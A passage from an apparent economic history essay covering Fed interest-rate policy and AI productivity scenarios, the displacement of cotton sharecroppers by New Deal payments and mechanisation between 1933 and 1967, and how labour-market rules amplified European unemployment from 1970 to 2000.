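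A weak jobs report on 4 December made the larger increase unlikely. Employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, though unemployment fell slightly to 4%. Investors then put the chance of a quarter-point rise on 9 December at nearly 97%, according to ABC News' *What does the weak jobs report mean for interest rates?* (2026). That rise would take the rate to between 4% and 4.25%.

With core inflation of 3.3%, no output gap and a neutral real rate of 1%, Taylor's rule gives an interest rate of 4.95%. The Fed's rate has been about 3.9% since September. That would fit the rule if the economy were producing about 2% less than it could, but Warsh said in August that the labour market was at full employment. It would also fit if underlying inflation were only about 2.6%, with oil and tariffs temporarily causing the rest. This second explanation is the better defence of the Fed's rate, because higher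 interest rates can't produce more oil. It would be stronger if there had been only a single shock, but inflation had already been above target for 65 months by August.

The choice of price index matters almost as much. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist quoted by Rugaber, estimated that core consumer prices rose by 2.8% in the year to October. He had to estimate because a government shutdown left no data for October 2025. With 2.8% instead of 3.3%, the rule gives 4.2%, close to the rate investors expected in December.

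### Three scenarios for AI

On 16 November Warsh described three ways AI might change the economy, based on modelling by Fed staff. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, 2026). In the best one, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In the second, growth is also fast, but AI replaces workers faster than they can find other jobs, and unemployment rises above its normal level (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). In the third, AI earns less than investors hoped, share prices drop and the economy slows.

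Barr had outlined a similar set of scenarios in February. In his "jobless boom", a large share of the population became almost unemployable, which went further than Warsh's second scenario. In his third, AI stopped improving, perhaps for lack of training data, electricity or capital. He thought the evidence so far best fitted gradual adoption, though young people starting out in jobs such as software development were already finding less work.

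Warsh's second and third scenarios would both begin with rising unemployment, but they call for different policies. After a crash, people lose jobs because others are spending less, and cheaper credit can bring the spending back. When AI has taken over people's work, extra spending may not create jobs they can do. Cook has warned that rate cuts may therefore fail to cure unemployment caused by AI, and could raise inflation instead. Barr made the same point about lasting job losses, and added that they would be hard to tell apart from temporary ones at the time. Training and payments would help people who lose work to AI more than a rate cut would.

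Rugaber (2026) noted in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that none of Warsh's scenarios dealt with inflation. Several of Warsh's colleagues worry about inflation, and some think AI will push interest rates up even if inflation falls. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, argued that if productivity grows permanently faster, companies will want to borrow more to invest. Barr added that families who expect higher pay will save less. Both effects raise the neutral real rate. Barr concluded that "the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

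If AI raises growth in capacity by one point a year and the Fed fails to notice, after a year officials will think the output gap is one point higher than it is, which makes the rate from Taylor's rule half a point too high. But in standard textbook models, an extra point of growth also raises the neutral rate by about a point. If the Fed misses that as well, its rate is about half a point too low overall. The error in the gap grows each year, so the two errors cancel after two years, and the rate is too high only after that. The link between growth and the neutral rate is probably weaker in practice, so the rate would become too high sooner. Still, even if Warsh is right about AI, rates need not be too high in the first years of the boom.

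### What each error would cost

If the Fed is too optimistic about productivity, inflation will last longer and reducing it will cost more output. Estimates vary widely, but past American disinflations cost very roughly 2% of a year's output for each point of inflation removed. At that rate, reversing the three-point increase in the worked example would cost about 6% of a year's output, or nearly $2 trillion. The Fed would also have to raise rates quickly, just when AI companies and their lenders have large debts to refinance.

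If the central bank is too pessimistic about productivity and holds output 3% below capacity, the country loses almost $1 trillion a year. Two years of this would cost as much as the optimistic mistake. High rates also discourage firms from buying equipment that would raise productivity later. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth*, an opinion article, makes this argument to defend Warsh. The argument has some merit, but the AI boom shows little sign of being held back. Warsh said in August that investment in equipment and in intangibles such as software had grown by about 9% in a year.

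Productivity figures alone would reveal either error too slowly. Quarterly growth has often strayed about three percentage points from its average. If each quarter's deviation were independent of the last, the average over 36 quarters, or nine years, would still be uncertain by 3 ÷ √36 = 0.5 points. Statisticians usually want an effect at least twice that size, so it would take nine years to confirm that the trend had risen by one point. A high quarter is often followed by a low one, which shortens the wait, but officials would still need several years.

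Other figures arrive sooner and can help show whether AI is expanding capacity. If it is, productivity should rise in the industries that use AI, such as finance and business services, as well as in those that sell chips and computing. Core inflation should also fall while unit labour costs stay low, and the share of goods and services whose prices are rising by more than 3% a year should move back towards a third. If unemployment rises because AI is replacing people, profits and output per hour should keep growing, whereas in an ordinary slump investment and company sales would fall as well.

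If the Fed had set rates too high, it would see inflation fall and unemployment rise in the government's monthly reports. Setting rates too low out of optimism about productivity is harder to recognise at present, because officials can attribute each bad inflation report to the war or to tariffs. Burns similarly blamed oil and food prices for much of the inflation of the 1970s, and he was partly right, which made it easier to miss the Fed's own contribution.

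## Tractors and farm payments in the American cotton South, 1933–1967

In 1933, after the Depression had more than halved the price of cotton, the US government began paying landowners to grow less of it. The payments raised owners' incomes but also gave them a reason to evict the families who worked their land, just as tractors were making those families easier to replace. The number of sharecroppers in the South fell from about 776,000 in 1930 to 541,000 in 1940.

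### Sharecropping and the harvest

A sharecropper worked a landlord's field for a share of the crop, usually half. The landlord supplied the land, a cabin, a mule and tools, and the cropper's family supplied the labour. The family bought food on credit all year, and the landlord deducted the debt from their share when he sold the cotton. *Share tenants* owned their own mules and tools and kept a larger share. In most states of the Deep South the law treated croppers as employees, so the landlord owned the crop and the cropper had only a claim to part of it as wages (Whatley 1983, *Labor for the Picking*).

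Cotton families ploughed and planted in spring, thinned and weeded the young plants with hoes in early summer, and picked by hand in autumn. By the 1920s a tractor could plough and plant, but manufacturers did not begin selling mechanical pickers in quantity until 1948, and hoeing lasted until weedkillers became good enough in the late 1950s.

A landlord who bought a tractor in 1925 could plough without his sharecroppers but still needed them at harvest. Hired pickers were scarce away from the towns, so he kept families on the land all year and paid them only after the cotton was picked. Since he was already supporting them, a tractor saved him little. Informed observers expected sharecropping to last until somebody built a working mechanical picker, and the number of sharecroppers was still rising in the late 1920s.

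### The Agricultural Adjustment Act

Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act (AAA) in May 1933 to raise farm prices. By an estimate for 1914–1929 that Whatley cites, a 10% rise in the price of cotton reduced sales by only about 1.2%, so growers as a group could earn more by selling less. But a farmer who cut back alone would lose income, so the government paid landowners to leave some cotton land idle. By 1935 its contracts covered 94% of the cotton land on which it based the payments (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, 2005). The Supreme Court struck down the act in January 1936, but Congress passed a similar one within seven weeks.

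Under the 1934 contract, the government paid rent of 3.5 cents for each pound the idle land would normally have grown, and a bonus of 1 cent a pound on 40% of the farm's usual crop. On land that croppers worked, the landlord kept all the rent and owed them half the bonus. The table uses an invented family on 20 acres that yield 200 pounds an acre. The cotton prices are close to the real ones, but the $9 an acre for hired hands in both years is a guess.

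| | 1932 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton planted | 20 acres | 12 acres |
| Price per pound | 6.5 cents | 12 cents |
| Value of the crop | $260 | $288 |
| Government payments | none | $72 |
| Family receives | $130 | $152 |
| Landlord receives | $130 | $208 |
| Cost of hiring hands instead | $180 | $108 |

In 1932 the landlord would have lost $50 by evicting the family and hiring hands. In 1934 he would have gained $44, because cotton was worth more and the smaller field needed less work. The real change was probably less abrupt, since hired hands may have been cheaper in 1932 than the table assumes. Cotton prices rose partly because Roosevelt took the dollar off gold.

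The family's $8 share of the $72 is close to what tenants actually received. *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal, 1944) reports that the average plantation tenant got $11 in 1934. Officials later divided the money more evenly and paid tenants directly, and by 1937 the average was $27, almost a tenth of a tenant family's cash income. But a fairer division made eviction more profitable. If the family in the table had been entitled to half of the $72, the landlord would have gained $72 by evicting them instead of $44.

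The contracts required landlords to keep their normal number of tenants, but hardly anyone enforced this. Time's mid-1930s report *Bootleg Slavery* described landlords whose lawyers had told them that the contract had "no legal teeth". About 7,000 croppers wrote to the programme's administrator, Chester Davis, to protest. Committees of local farmers, almost all white, judged the complaints, and Black farmers could seldom vote for committee members. Early in 1935 some of the programme's lawyers tried to interpret the contract as protecting the particular families on the land, and Davis had several of these lawyers dismissed.

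### Evidence from the cotton counties

Whatley studied 23 counties in the Mississippi Delta, the flat river land of Mississippi, Arkansas and Louisiana, where plantations owned most of the farmland. He estimated how many tenants landlords would remove if they cared only about income, and the estimate was close to the number who actually left. He thinks this is because two errors in the estimate cancelled out. It ignored that some landlords kept their tenants and shared the farm payments with them, which reduced the number who left. It also ignored that evicted families competed for day work, which lowered pickers' wages and made eviction more attractive. The close match is therefore weaker evidence for his explanation than it first appears.

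Comparisons between counties are better evidence. Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South*, found that the cotton programme played a significant part in displacing tenants. Fishback (2018) explains in *The Newest on the New Deal* that the number of croppers fell further in counties that received more cotton money, by similar amounts for Black and white families. The number of managing tenants, who ran their own plots, fell more among Black families than among white ones. The 1934 contract entitled managing tenants to half the rent on idle land, so a landlord could gain by turning them into croppers.

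Counties with large farms received more money, and large farms were also the most likely to buy tractors even without government payments. Statistical controls only partly separate the effect of the payments from that of farm size. Changes in death rates are still consistent with the payments having hurt and displaced poor families. Infant deaths, which are usually most common among the poor, were higher in southern counties with more AAA spending, among both Black and white families. Malaria deaths fell, apparently because poor families moved out of the worst areas.

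The share of American farms with a tractor rose from 16.8% in 1930 to 32.4% in 1940, and Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen found that New Deal money sped up the increase. They estimated the effect of AAA payments less precisely than that of cheap government farm loans, which may have mattered more.

The economist Lee Alston instead attributed the decline of tenancy to rapidly improving tractors, because a landlord could supervise a few hired drivers more easily than many men with mules. He also argued that landlords could take a tenant's government money without evicting anyone, by offering a smaller share of the crop. Records from plantations in Jefferson County, Arkansas, give Alston some support. Between 1930 and 1937, hired workers there moved up to become croppers, croppers mostly stayed croppers, and tenants moved down.

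But those records end before much of the decline in cropper numbers. Landowners had made most of the cuts in cotton land by 1935, yet most of the decline came later. Myrdal suggested that planters at first kept their cropper families in case they needed them again, because they expected the programme to be temporary, especially after the Supreme Court's ruling. Once tenants gained a larger legal share of the payments, landlords had more to gain by removing them. This explanation fits both the county comparisons and the Arkansas records.

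### The mechanical picker

International Harvester began mass-producing mechanical cotton pickers in April 1948, and the machines replaced hand labour over the following decades. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse*, calculated what growers in twelve states could expect to pay to harvest a pound of cotton, in cents at 1960 prices.

| | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
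|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Western growers switched to mechanical pickers almost at once, while those in the Southeast picked nearly everything by hand through the 1950s. Delta planters switched more slowly than expected given their costs, partly because they still needed people to hoe. Across the twelve states, the amount of cotton picked by hand fell by about 9% a year, to roughly a quarter of its 1949 level by 1964.

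Many economists thought that better jobs elsewhere had drawn hand pickers away. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to factory wages and 21% to machines. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, put the shares at 60% and 40%, and argued that workers left the Delta first and the mechanical picker then allowed cotton farming to continue.

Pay for picking cotton fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964. If workers had left mainly for better jobs, growers would have had to pay the remaining pickers more. Grove and Heinicke also considered causes that the earlier studies had ignored. They attributed about half or more of the decline in hand picking to cheaper machines, 3% to 21% to falling cotton prices and at most 26% to wages outside farming. Higher yields partly offset the decline by adding cotton to pick.

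These shares depend on how the model treats the bigger harvests. If it assumes that bigger harvests make people more willing to pick but do not make growers want more pickers, the machine's share drops to 10%. That assumption is hard to defend, because a grower with a heavier crop needs more pickers. Holley's account may still be right for the 1940s, when war industries were hiring and growers could not yet buy a mechanical picker. Jerome (2020), a thesis on the Delta, also found that planters turned to machines after migration had raised their labour costs.

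The government also repeated its 1930s policy of paying growers to take land out of cotton. In 1956–58 and again in 1964, the Soil Bank programme paid them to plant grass on cotton land. In 1958 they withdrew 4.9 million acres, equal to 29% of the acreage planted with cotton in 1956. Grove and Heinicke estimate that something common to those four years, most likely the Soil Bank, reduced hand-picked cotton by at least 14%. Congress had doubled agricultural research funds in 1946, which helped scientists develop a fully mechanised crop. It rejected proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move.

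### The farm minimum wage of 1967

When Congress set the first national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour in 1938, it left out farm workers. Northern farmhands already earned more than that, but southern ones earned about 10 cents, according to the news site Quartz. *Farm Workers and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (Linder 1987) attributes the exclusion to racial discrimination. A 1966 amendment extended the minimum wage to larger farms, which had to pay at least $1 an hour from February 1967 and $1.30 by 1969. Many day workers in the Delta had been earning about $3 for a day of ten hours or more.

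Planters no longer needed most of these workers, since machines picked most of the crop and weedkillers could replace hoeing by hand. Many hired far fewer people that spring. Critics concluded that the law had hurried the poorest workers out of their last jobs. Its supporters had wanted to end an unfair exemption, and on average the evidence favours them. Derenoncourt and Montialoux (2020), in *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*, show that the amendment covered farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other employers, which together employed nearly a third of Black workers. They credit it with more than a fifth of the fall in the racial earnings gap in those years and find no significant loss of jobs overall.

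*The Economic Impact of a High National Minimum Wage* (Bailey, DiNardo and Stuart, 2021) compared regions where the new minimum was high relative to local pay with regions where it was not. Wages rose sharply and total employment fell only modestly, but there were signs of larger job losses among Black men. Neither study isolates cotton. Restaurants had no machine to replace their cooks, but planters could spray herbicide instead of hiring women to hoe, so a small average effect on jobs is compatible with a large one in the Delta.

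### What displaced families could fall back on

The Social Security Act of 1935 created federal old-age pensions and led the states to set up unemployment insurance, but Congress left farm and domestic workers out of both. A cotton picker who lost his job in 1950 therefore could not claim the weekly unemployment pay available to a laid-off car worker in Detroit. Fishback cites a calculation that the pension rules excluded 65% of Black workers and 45% of native-born white workers.

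Historians disagree about why farm and domestic workers were excluded from pensions and unemployment insurance. Linder and others see the exclusion as a concession to southern congressmen who wanted to keep Black labour cheap. DeWitt (2010), in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*, finds no good evidence for this. Officials at the time worried about collecting contributions from scattered farms and households, and several foreign schemes had also left these workers out. On either view, the exclusion had nothing to do with tractors. Pensions reached regular farm workers in the 1950s. Unemployment insurance reached those on larger farms only in 1978, and coverage still has gaps.

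Local officials controlled most other help. In surveys from 1933 and 1935, a smaller share of Black people than of white people in the rural South received relief. Planters also found relief useful, because the government fed their workers' families in the off-season and planters could rehire them when work resumed. In the 1960s several Delta counties replaced free surplus food with food stamps, which families had to buy, so people without any cash ate worse just as field work was disappearing.

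Poll taxes, literacy tests and violence kept most Black southerners from voting. In Mississippi, fewer than 7% of Black adults were registered in 1964. Whatley argues that this made it politically safe for Roosevelt to accept the evictions, since he needed the support of southern congressmen and the evicted families could not vote. Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that southern landowners blocked federal welfare programmes while they needed cheap labour, and stopped only when machines had replaced it. If so, the families who lost their work to the mechanical picker got federal help late partly because planters had needed their labour for so long.

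### Tractors without the payments

We can apply the amplification formula to the 1930s by holding the Depression constant and varying only the tractors and the payments. Tractors alone would probably have displaced few croppers before 1940, because landlords still needed pickers. The payments alone would have displaced many. Croppers were disappearing even in the Southeast, where Myrdal found that machinery had made little difference by the early 1940s. The county comparisons measure the effect of the payments in places that also had tractors, so they combine the harm of the policy with the amplification, which was probably the smaller part.

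Without the AAA, cotton would have stayed cheap, and Myrdal thought growers would eventually have cut production anyway. The programme also raised incomes for owners and for the tenants who stayed. By one estimate, the programme, government loans and state bans on foreclosure together saved between 28,000 and 120,000 farms from failing. Officials could still have avoided some of the evictions by paying for idle land without making it profitable to remove the people on it.

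In the 1950s the technology did more of the damage. Machines would have ended most hand picking under any farm policy, though the Soil Bank sped the decline. The exclusion of farm workers from unemployment insurance in 1935 amplified the harm more than the Soil Bank did. It would have left seasonal workers hungry in winter even without the mechanical picker, but because of the picker, hundreds of thousands of people lost their main trade with no claim to unemployment pay. A few months of payments would not have replaced that trade, but they could have paid for a move or a search for other work. The 1967 minimum wage would have raised pay with few job losses if planters had still depended on hand labor, so weedkillers and pickers caused part of the harm it did to field hands.

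About a quarter of southern farm operators were croppers in 1930, so a flaw in the AAA contract affected a large part of the region. The effects came slowly, since landlords made new agreements with cropper families every winter, and officials had several years to see what was happening. They changed how they divided the payments, and they could also have written a stricter contract without a new law or a new machine, but they lacked a political reason to protect people who could not vote.

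Repeal would have done little for families who had already left. Those who reached northern cities often earned more than they had in the fields, though many faced segregation and unemployment. Others stayed, and Grove and Heinicke note that the old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the country.

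## Labour-market rules and the rise of European unemployment, 1970–2000

In the 1960s about 2% of Western Europe's workers were unemployed, a lower rate than in the United States. Then productivity growth slowed in every rich country. Technology was still improving, but more slowly than workers and governments had come to expect. The Fed misjudged the same slowdown in the 1970s. European unemployment rose for most of the next two decades and peaked at 10.4% in 1993.

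Countries had similar slowdowns but very different unemployment. Spain's rate reached 24% in 1994, as reported at the time, while neighbouring Portugal's stayed below 9% throughout the 1980s and 1990s. The table gives averages for 19 rich countries from *Labor Market Institutions and Unemployment* (Baker, Glyn and colleagues, 2002). The spread is the standard deviation, which is larger when countries differ more.

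| | Unemployment | Spread | Productivity growth per year | Real interest rate | Benefits as share of past pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–64 | 2.1% | 1.7 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 28.0% |
| 1970–74 | 2.5% | 1.7 | 3.1% | −0.2% | 34.6% |
| 1975–79 | 4.3% | 2.3 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 43.2% |
| 1980–84 | 6.9% | 3.9 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 45.4% |
| 1990–94 | 8.8% | 4.1 | 1.5% | 5.9% | 48.5% |
| 1995–99 | 8.2% | 4.0 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 47.9% |

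Olivier Blanchard argues in *Explaining European Unemployment* (2004) that shocks alone can't explain these figures. If they could, countries with similar shocks would have had similar unemployment, and unemployment would have fallen once the shocks passed. Oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s but fell back in the 1980s, and workers were unlikely to still expect 1960s pay rises a generation later.

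Labour-market rules alone don't explain the rise in European unemployment. The rules differed from country to country, but governments had adopted most of them before unemployment rose. Denmark and the Netherlands had generous protection and unemployment below 5% when Blanchard wrote. Benefits became more generous on average, but over two-fifths of the increase in generosity between the early 1960s and the late 1970s came before unemployment had risen much.

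### The pay rises that firms could afford

Blanchard (2005) explains in *European Unemployment* why slower productivity growth reduces employment. In the long run, wages can grow as fast as technology improves without forcing firms to cut staff. In the largest European economies, this safe rate of wage growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s to about 2% by the late 1970s.

Suppose workers still ask for a 5% raise when firms can afford 2%. After a year wages are 3% too high, and firms cut jobs until higher unemployment leads workers to ask for less. Unemployment has to rise by 3 points if each extra point lowers wage demands by 1%, and by 6 points if each lowers them by only 0.5%.

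Unemployment should then fall back as workers get used to slower growth. Labour-market rules can make the rise larger and the recovery slower by weakening the effect of unemployment on pay. Unions negotiate mainly for people with jobs, and strict dismissal rules give those people less reason to fear losing their jobs. Someone who has been out of work for two years is also a weak competitor for most jobs. Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell found in the 1980s that short-term unemployment held down wage growth but long-term unemployment seemed not to.

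### An equation for shocks and rules

The best-known answer to the puzzle is that shocks and rules interact. Blanchard and Wolfers (1999), in *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment*, tested this on 20 rich countries, using averages for five-year periods since 1960. The Economic Journal published the paper in 2000. Their simpler equation is:

uᵢₜ = cᵢ + dₜ × (1 + b₁Xᵢ₁ + b₂Xᵢ₂ + … + b₈Xᵢ₈) + eᵢₜ

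Here uᵢₜ is the unemployment rate in country i during period t, and cᵢ is a constant for each country. The shock dₜ is the same for every country in a given period, and the method infers it from how unemployment moved in all 20 countries. Each X is the difference between one of a country's labour-market rules and the 20-country average. Each b is how much one unit of that difference enlarges the shock's effect, and eᵢₜ is the part of unemployment the equation doesn't explain.

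Blanchard and Wolfers expected six of the eight rules, or *institutions*, to enlarge a shock: the level of unemployment benefits, how long they last, employment protection, taxes on labour, union membership, and the share of workers covered by union agreements. They expected the other two to reduce it: coordination in wage bargaining, and spending on training and job placement. Bargaining is coordinated when unions and employers settle pay together across much of the economy.

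The table shows the equation applied to two invented countries. The values of b are Blanchard and Wolfers's estimates, as reproduced in Bertola's *European Unemployment Revisited* (2017). Both countries are average on the other four rules.

| Rule | b | Country A compared with average | Effect | Country B compared with average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, as % of past pay | 0.0172 | 20 points higher | +0.34 | 10 points lower | −0.17 |
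| Duration of benefits, in years | 0.207 | 1 year longer | +0.21 | 1 year shorter | −0.21 |
| Employment protection, ranked from 1 to 20 | 0.0455 | 5 places stricter | +0.23 | 5 places looser | −0.23 |
| Lack of coordination, in steps | 0.304 | 1 step less coordinated | +0.30 | average | 0 |
| Total | | | +1.08 | | −0.61 |

The common shock is therefore multiplied by 2.08 in country A and by 0.39 in country B. According to *A shocking error* (The Economist, 1999), Blanchard and Wolfers estimated that unemployment had risen by 7.2 points since 1960 in a country with average rules. The same shock would have raised unemployment by 15 points in country A and by less than 3 in country B.

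Spain resembles country A. In *Spanish Unemployment*, Bentolila and Jimeno (2003) used the equation to predict a rise in unemployment of 13.9 percentage points between 1970–74 and 1995–99, compared with an actual rise of about 17 points. With average labour-market rules, the predicted rise was only 6.7 points. Benefits and employment protection account for more than three-quarters of the difference between the two predictions.

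In the amplification formula, 6.7 points is the harm from the shock alone. The rules alone add nothing, because the equation multiplies them by the shock. The amplification is therefore the remaining 7.2 points, more than half of the predicted rise. The baseline is average rules rather than the absence of harmful rules. The comparison also leaves out any rule that raises unemployment by the same amount in good times and bad, since that effect is included in the country's constant.

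According to the article, unemployment across the 20 countries rose twice as much under the strictest employment protection as under the loosest, and nearly five times as much with the most generous benefits as with the least generous. The article also reports a fourfold difference for coordinated bargaining, but it reverses the direction. The estimates and Blanchard's own summary both show that unemployment rose most where bargaining was least coordinated.

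### Measuring the shocks

A single common shock is a crude assumption, so Blanchard and Wolfers also tried a version with three shocks measured separately in each country: slower productivity growth, the real interest rate, and shifts in labour demand. High interest rates discourage firms from buying equipment, and firms with less equipment need fewer workers. A shift in labour demand means that firms employ fewer people than wages and the cost of capital would lead them to.

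According to the article, the fall in productivity growth from about 5% a year to 2% added 1.3 percentage points to unemployment, and a five-point rise in real interest rates added three points. In France and Spain, workers' share of national income fell by a tenth, which added about two points.

The relative importance of the shocks is much less certain, and the productivity slowdown may have been the main cause of Spain's unemployment or a fairly minor one. When Bentolila and Jimeno measured the rise in Spain's unemployment rate from 1970–74, they attributed six points to productivity, four to labour demand and one to interest rates. When they started five years later, they attributed 7.6 points to interest rates and only 2.7 to productivity. Spain's real interest rates had been as low as −9% in 1978, so they show a very large increase when measured from the late 1970s.

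### Dismissal rules in Spain

Spanish law entitled a permanent employee dismissed for economic reasons to 20 days' pay for each year of service, or 45 days if a court ruled the dismissal unfair. Judges ruled against the employer in about 72% of the cases they heard, so most firms settled before going to court.

High dismissal costs have two opposite effects on unemployment. Firms lay off fewer people, but they also hire more cautiously, and employees who are hard to replace can bargain for higher pay. Blanchard concludes that employment protection lengthens spells of unemployment but has an uncertain effect on the unemployment rate. The average spell in France had grown to more than a year by the early 2000s, compared with about three months in the United States.

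Spain tried to reduce unemployment in 1984 by letting firms hire people for any work on temporary contracts, with little or no severance pay. About a third of employees soon had such contracts. Permanent employees kept their protection and could push for higher pay until the early 1990s, knowing that the firm would dismiss temporary staff first. The reform probably reduced long-term unemployment, but employment rose and fell more sharply with the economy.

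### When displaced workers lose their skills

Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent proposed a different interaction in 1998. They argued that the economy had become more turbulent, meaning that people who lost their jobs also lost more of the skills they had been paid for. Benefits tied to past wages then make it sensible to refuse the jobs on offer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine operator earns 3,000 marks a month and receives unemployment benefit of 70% of that, or 2,100 marks, when his factory closes. In calm times he can use the same skills at another factory for 2,800, so he takes the job and the benefit costs the state little. In turbulent times his skills are obsolete and his best offer is 1,900. He stays on benefits, and after two years his remaining skills would earn him only 1,500. If the benefit had been 1,200 marks, he would have taken the job at 1,900 and begun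 to learn new work. The higher benefit protects him well during a short gap between similar jobs, but it keeps him out of work when his trade disappears.

Blanchard finds the theory appealing but considers the direct evidence that laid-off workers were losing more skills "so far very limited". Job losses and new hiring in France showed no upward trend between 1985 and 1996, but this doesn't disprove the theory, because the same number of people could lose their jobs while each lost more skill. Sales at large companies did become more volatile, which suggests some increase in turbulence.

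The theory is also sensitive to its assumptions about who loses skills. Wouter den Haan, Christian Haefke and Garey Ramey later showed that if workers also risk losing skills when they quit, more of them stay in their jobs in turbulent times, and unemployment can fall.

### Doubts about the data

A group of economists sceptical of deregulation, Dean Baker, Andrew Glyn, David Howell and John Schmitt, tested these claims in a series of papers. In their 2002 paper, they plotted unemployment in the 1980s and 1990s against each kind of rule separately and found little or no relationship. Such plots can't settle whether Blanchard and Wolfers are right, because their theory is about several rules and a shock acting together. The group also found, more damagingly, that the results of the statistical studies changed with the measures and periods used. With the most comprehensive measures available,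 the rules explained only a minor part of the differences in how unemployment had changed.

Much of the trouble is in turning laws into numbers. One influential set of figures from the 1990s put the duration of Dutch unemployment benefits at four years, and another put it at two. In the mid-1980s the insurance benefit actually lasted from six months to five years, depending on a worker's employment record, and was followed by a smaller benefit. In *Unemployment and Labor Market Institutions*, Baker, Glyn and colleagues (2004) also found weaknesses in the data behind an influential International Monetary Fund report that called for deregulation. After rerunning its analysis with small changes, they concluded that the case for deregulation was not well founded.

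The historical data on employment protection are especially weak. Howell, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Are Protective Labor Market Institutions Really at the Root of Unemployment?*, describe how Blanchard and Wolfers built their series. The OECD had scored dismissal rules in the late 1980s and the late 1990s. Blanchard and Wolfers used these two scores to cover four five-year periods and took the 1960s and 1970s from an older index, which counted only severance pay and notice for manual workers with ten years' service.

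This series doesn't affect the main result, which used one fixed score for each country. But when Blanchard and Wolfers used scores that changed over time, their results became weaker. If their explanation were right and the measurements accurate, the extra detail should have made the results stronger.

Blanchard and Wolfers also warned of "research Darwinism". Experts scored the rules when they already knew which countries had high unemployment, and measures that explained unemployment well were more likely to stay in use. The equation must also separate the effects of eight rules using only 20 countries. Observing the same countries repeatedly helps to identify the shocks but adds no examples of different rules.

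Even the unemployment figures are uncertain. Howell and colleagues found that Dutch unemployment fell by more than nine percentage points between 1982 and 2003 on one set of figures and by four on another. When statisticians revised the definition of unemployment, Spain's peak rate changed from 24% to 18.4%.

### Tight money

Between 1980 and 1986, average inflation in 15 Western European countries fell from 12.5% to 3%, because central banks raised interest rates and accepted higher unemployment. In 1997 Laurence Ball argued that this disinflation was a central cause of the lasting rise in unemployment. Countries where inflation fell furthest and took longest to fall had the largest increases in the unemployment rate at which inflation was stable. Palley (2004) blames "self-inflicted dysfunctional macroeconomic policy" and adds that countries tightened policy at the same time, so each country's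 exports to its neighbours also fell.

Inflation was roughly stable in the late 1980s with unemployment at 8% or 9%, which seems to count against blaming a shortage of spending, since that should keep pushing inflation down. Ball explains the stable inflation by arguing that a long slump does lasting damage, because people out of work for years lose skills and stop competing for jobs. He also found that long-lasting unemployment benefits made the damage worse.

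Ball and Blanchard therefore agree that labour-market rules and shocks interacted, but Blanchard and Wolfers treat high interest rates as one of the shocks, while Ball treats them as the policy mistake. If central banks could have reduced inflation with less unemployment, part of the harm that the equation attributes to labour rules came from a second policy mistake.

Easier money would also have had drawbacks. Real interest rates were close to zero or negative in much of Europe in the 1970s, which delayed some of the unemployment but raised inflation. Blanchard thinks a steadier policy would have produced higher unemployment at first but a shorter slump.

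### The equation after 2000

In a study first circulated in 2016, Bertola reproduced the original results and then extended the data to 2014. The equation with a common shock held up fairly well. Benefit levels, employment protection and bargaining coordination still had significant effects over the whole period. The effects of taxes, union membership, and training and job placement became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

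In the later part of the data, the version with measured shocks linked faster productivity growth to higher unemployment, the opposite of the relationship in the original study. This link became insignificant once each country's balance of payments with the rest of the world was included. An extra 1% of GDP in net outflows went with about 0.4 points more unemployment. Money flowing into countries such as Spain after they joined the euro paid for building and created jobs, which disappeared when the money stopped.

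Bertola warns that capital flows may be a result of economic conditions as well as a cause. A slump reduces imports, for example, which makes a country look as if it is sending more money abroad. He also found that countries with outflows were more likely to cut benefits and labour taxes. So governments change these rules in response to economic trouble, which makes it harder to treat the rules as an independent cause of unemployment.

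### Rules that did little harm before 1970

The contrast with the 1960s is the best evidence that a rule's effect depends on the shock. Dismissal rules cost firms little then because firms rarely laid anyone off, and generous benefits were cheap because few people claimed them. Many of the same rules became costly once firms had to shrink. The later recovery also fits this account. By 2005 the median unemployment rate in Howell and colleagues' 19 countries had fallen to 5.2%, from 8.8% in the early 1990s, and the spread between countries had roughly halved. Most governments had only partly loosened their rules, so looser rules alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

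But the rules changed over this period. Blanchard and two colleagues studied French law and found that the government had responded to the slump of the mid-1970s by making benefits much more generous and dismissal much harder. These measures would have been reasonable if the slump had been short, as officials expected. Later governments reversed most of them, but mainly by adding temporary contracts, which left some workers well protected and others barely protected. Part of the harm therefore came from rules adopted in response to the shock, which were not unrelated mistakes.

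Nobody has convincingly explained why unemployment differed between Spain and Portugal. Both had revolutions or transitions to democracy in the 1970s, followed by large wage increases, and both had strict employment protection. Blanchard doubts that the explanations, including his own, are "much more than ex-post rationalizations". He and the economist Thomas Philippon had earlier found that countries where unions and employers trusted each other did better. Dutch unions, for instance, accepted smaller pay rises from the early 1980s because they had come to believe that this would create jobs.

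These studies support the claim that labour-market rules amplify economic shocks better than they support any estimate of how much. They are also a poor guide to a technology that speeds up productivity growth, because the original shock was a productivity slowdown and the relationship later changed sign. Ljungqvist and Sargent's theory is closer to what happens when machines replace a trade, but it has the least direct evidence.

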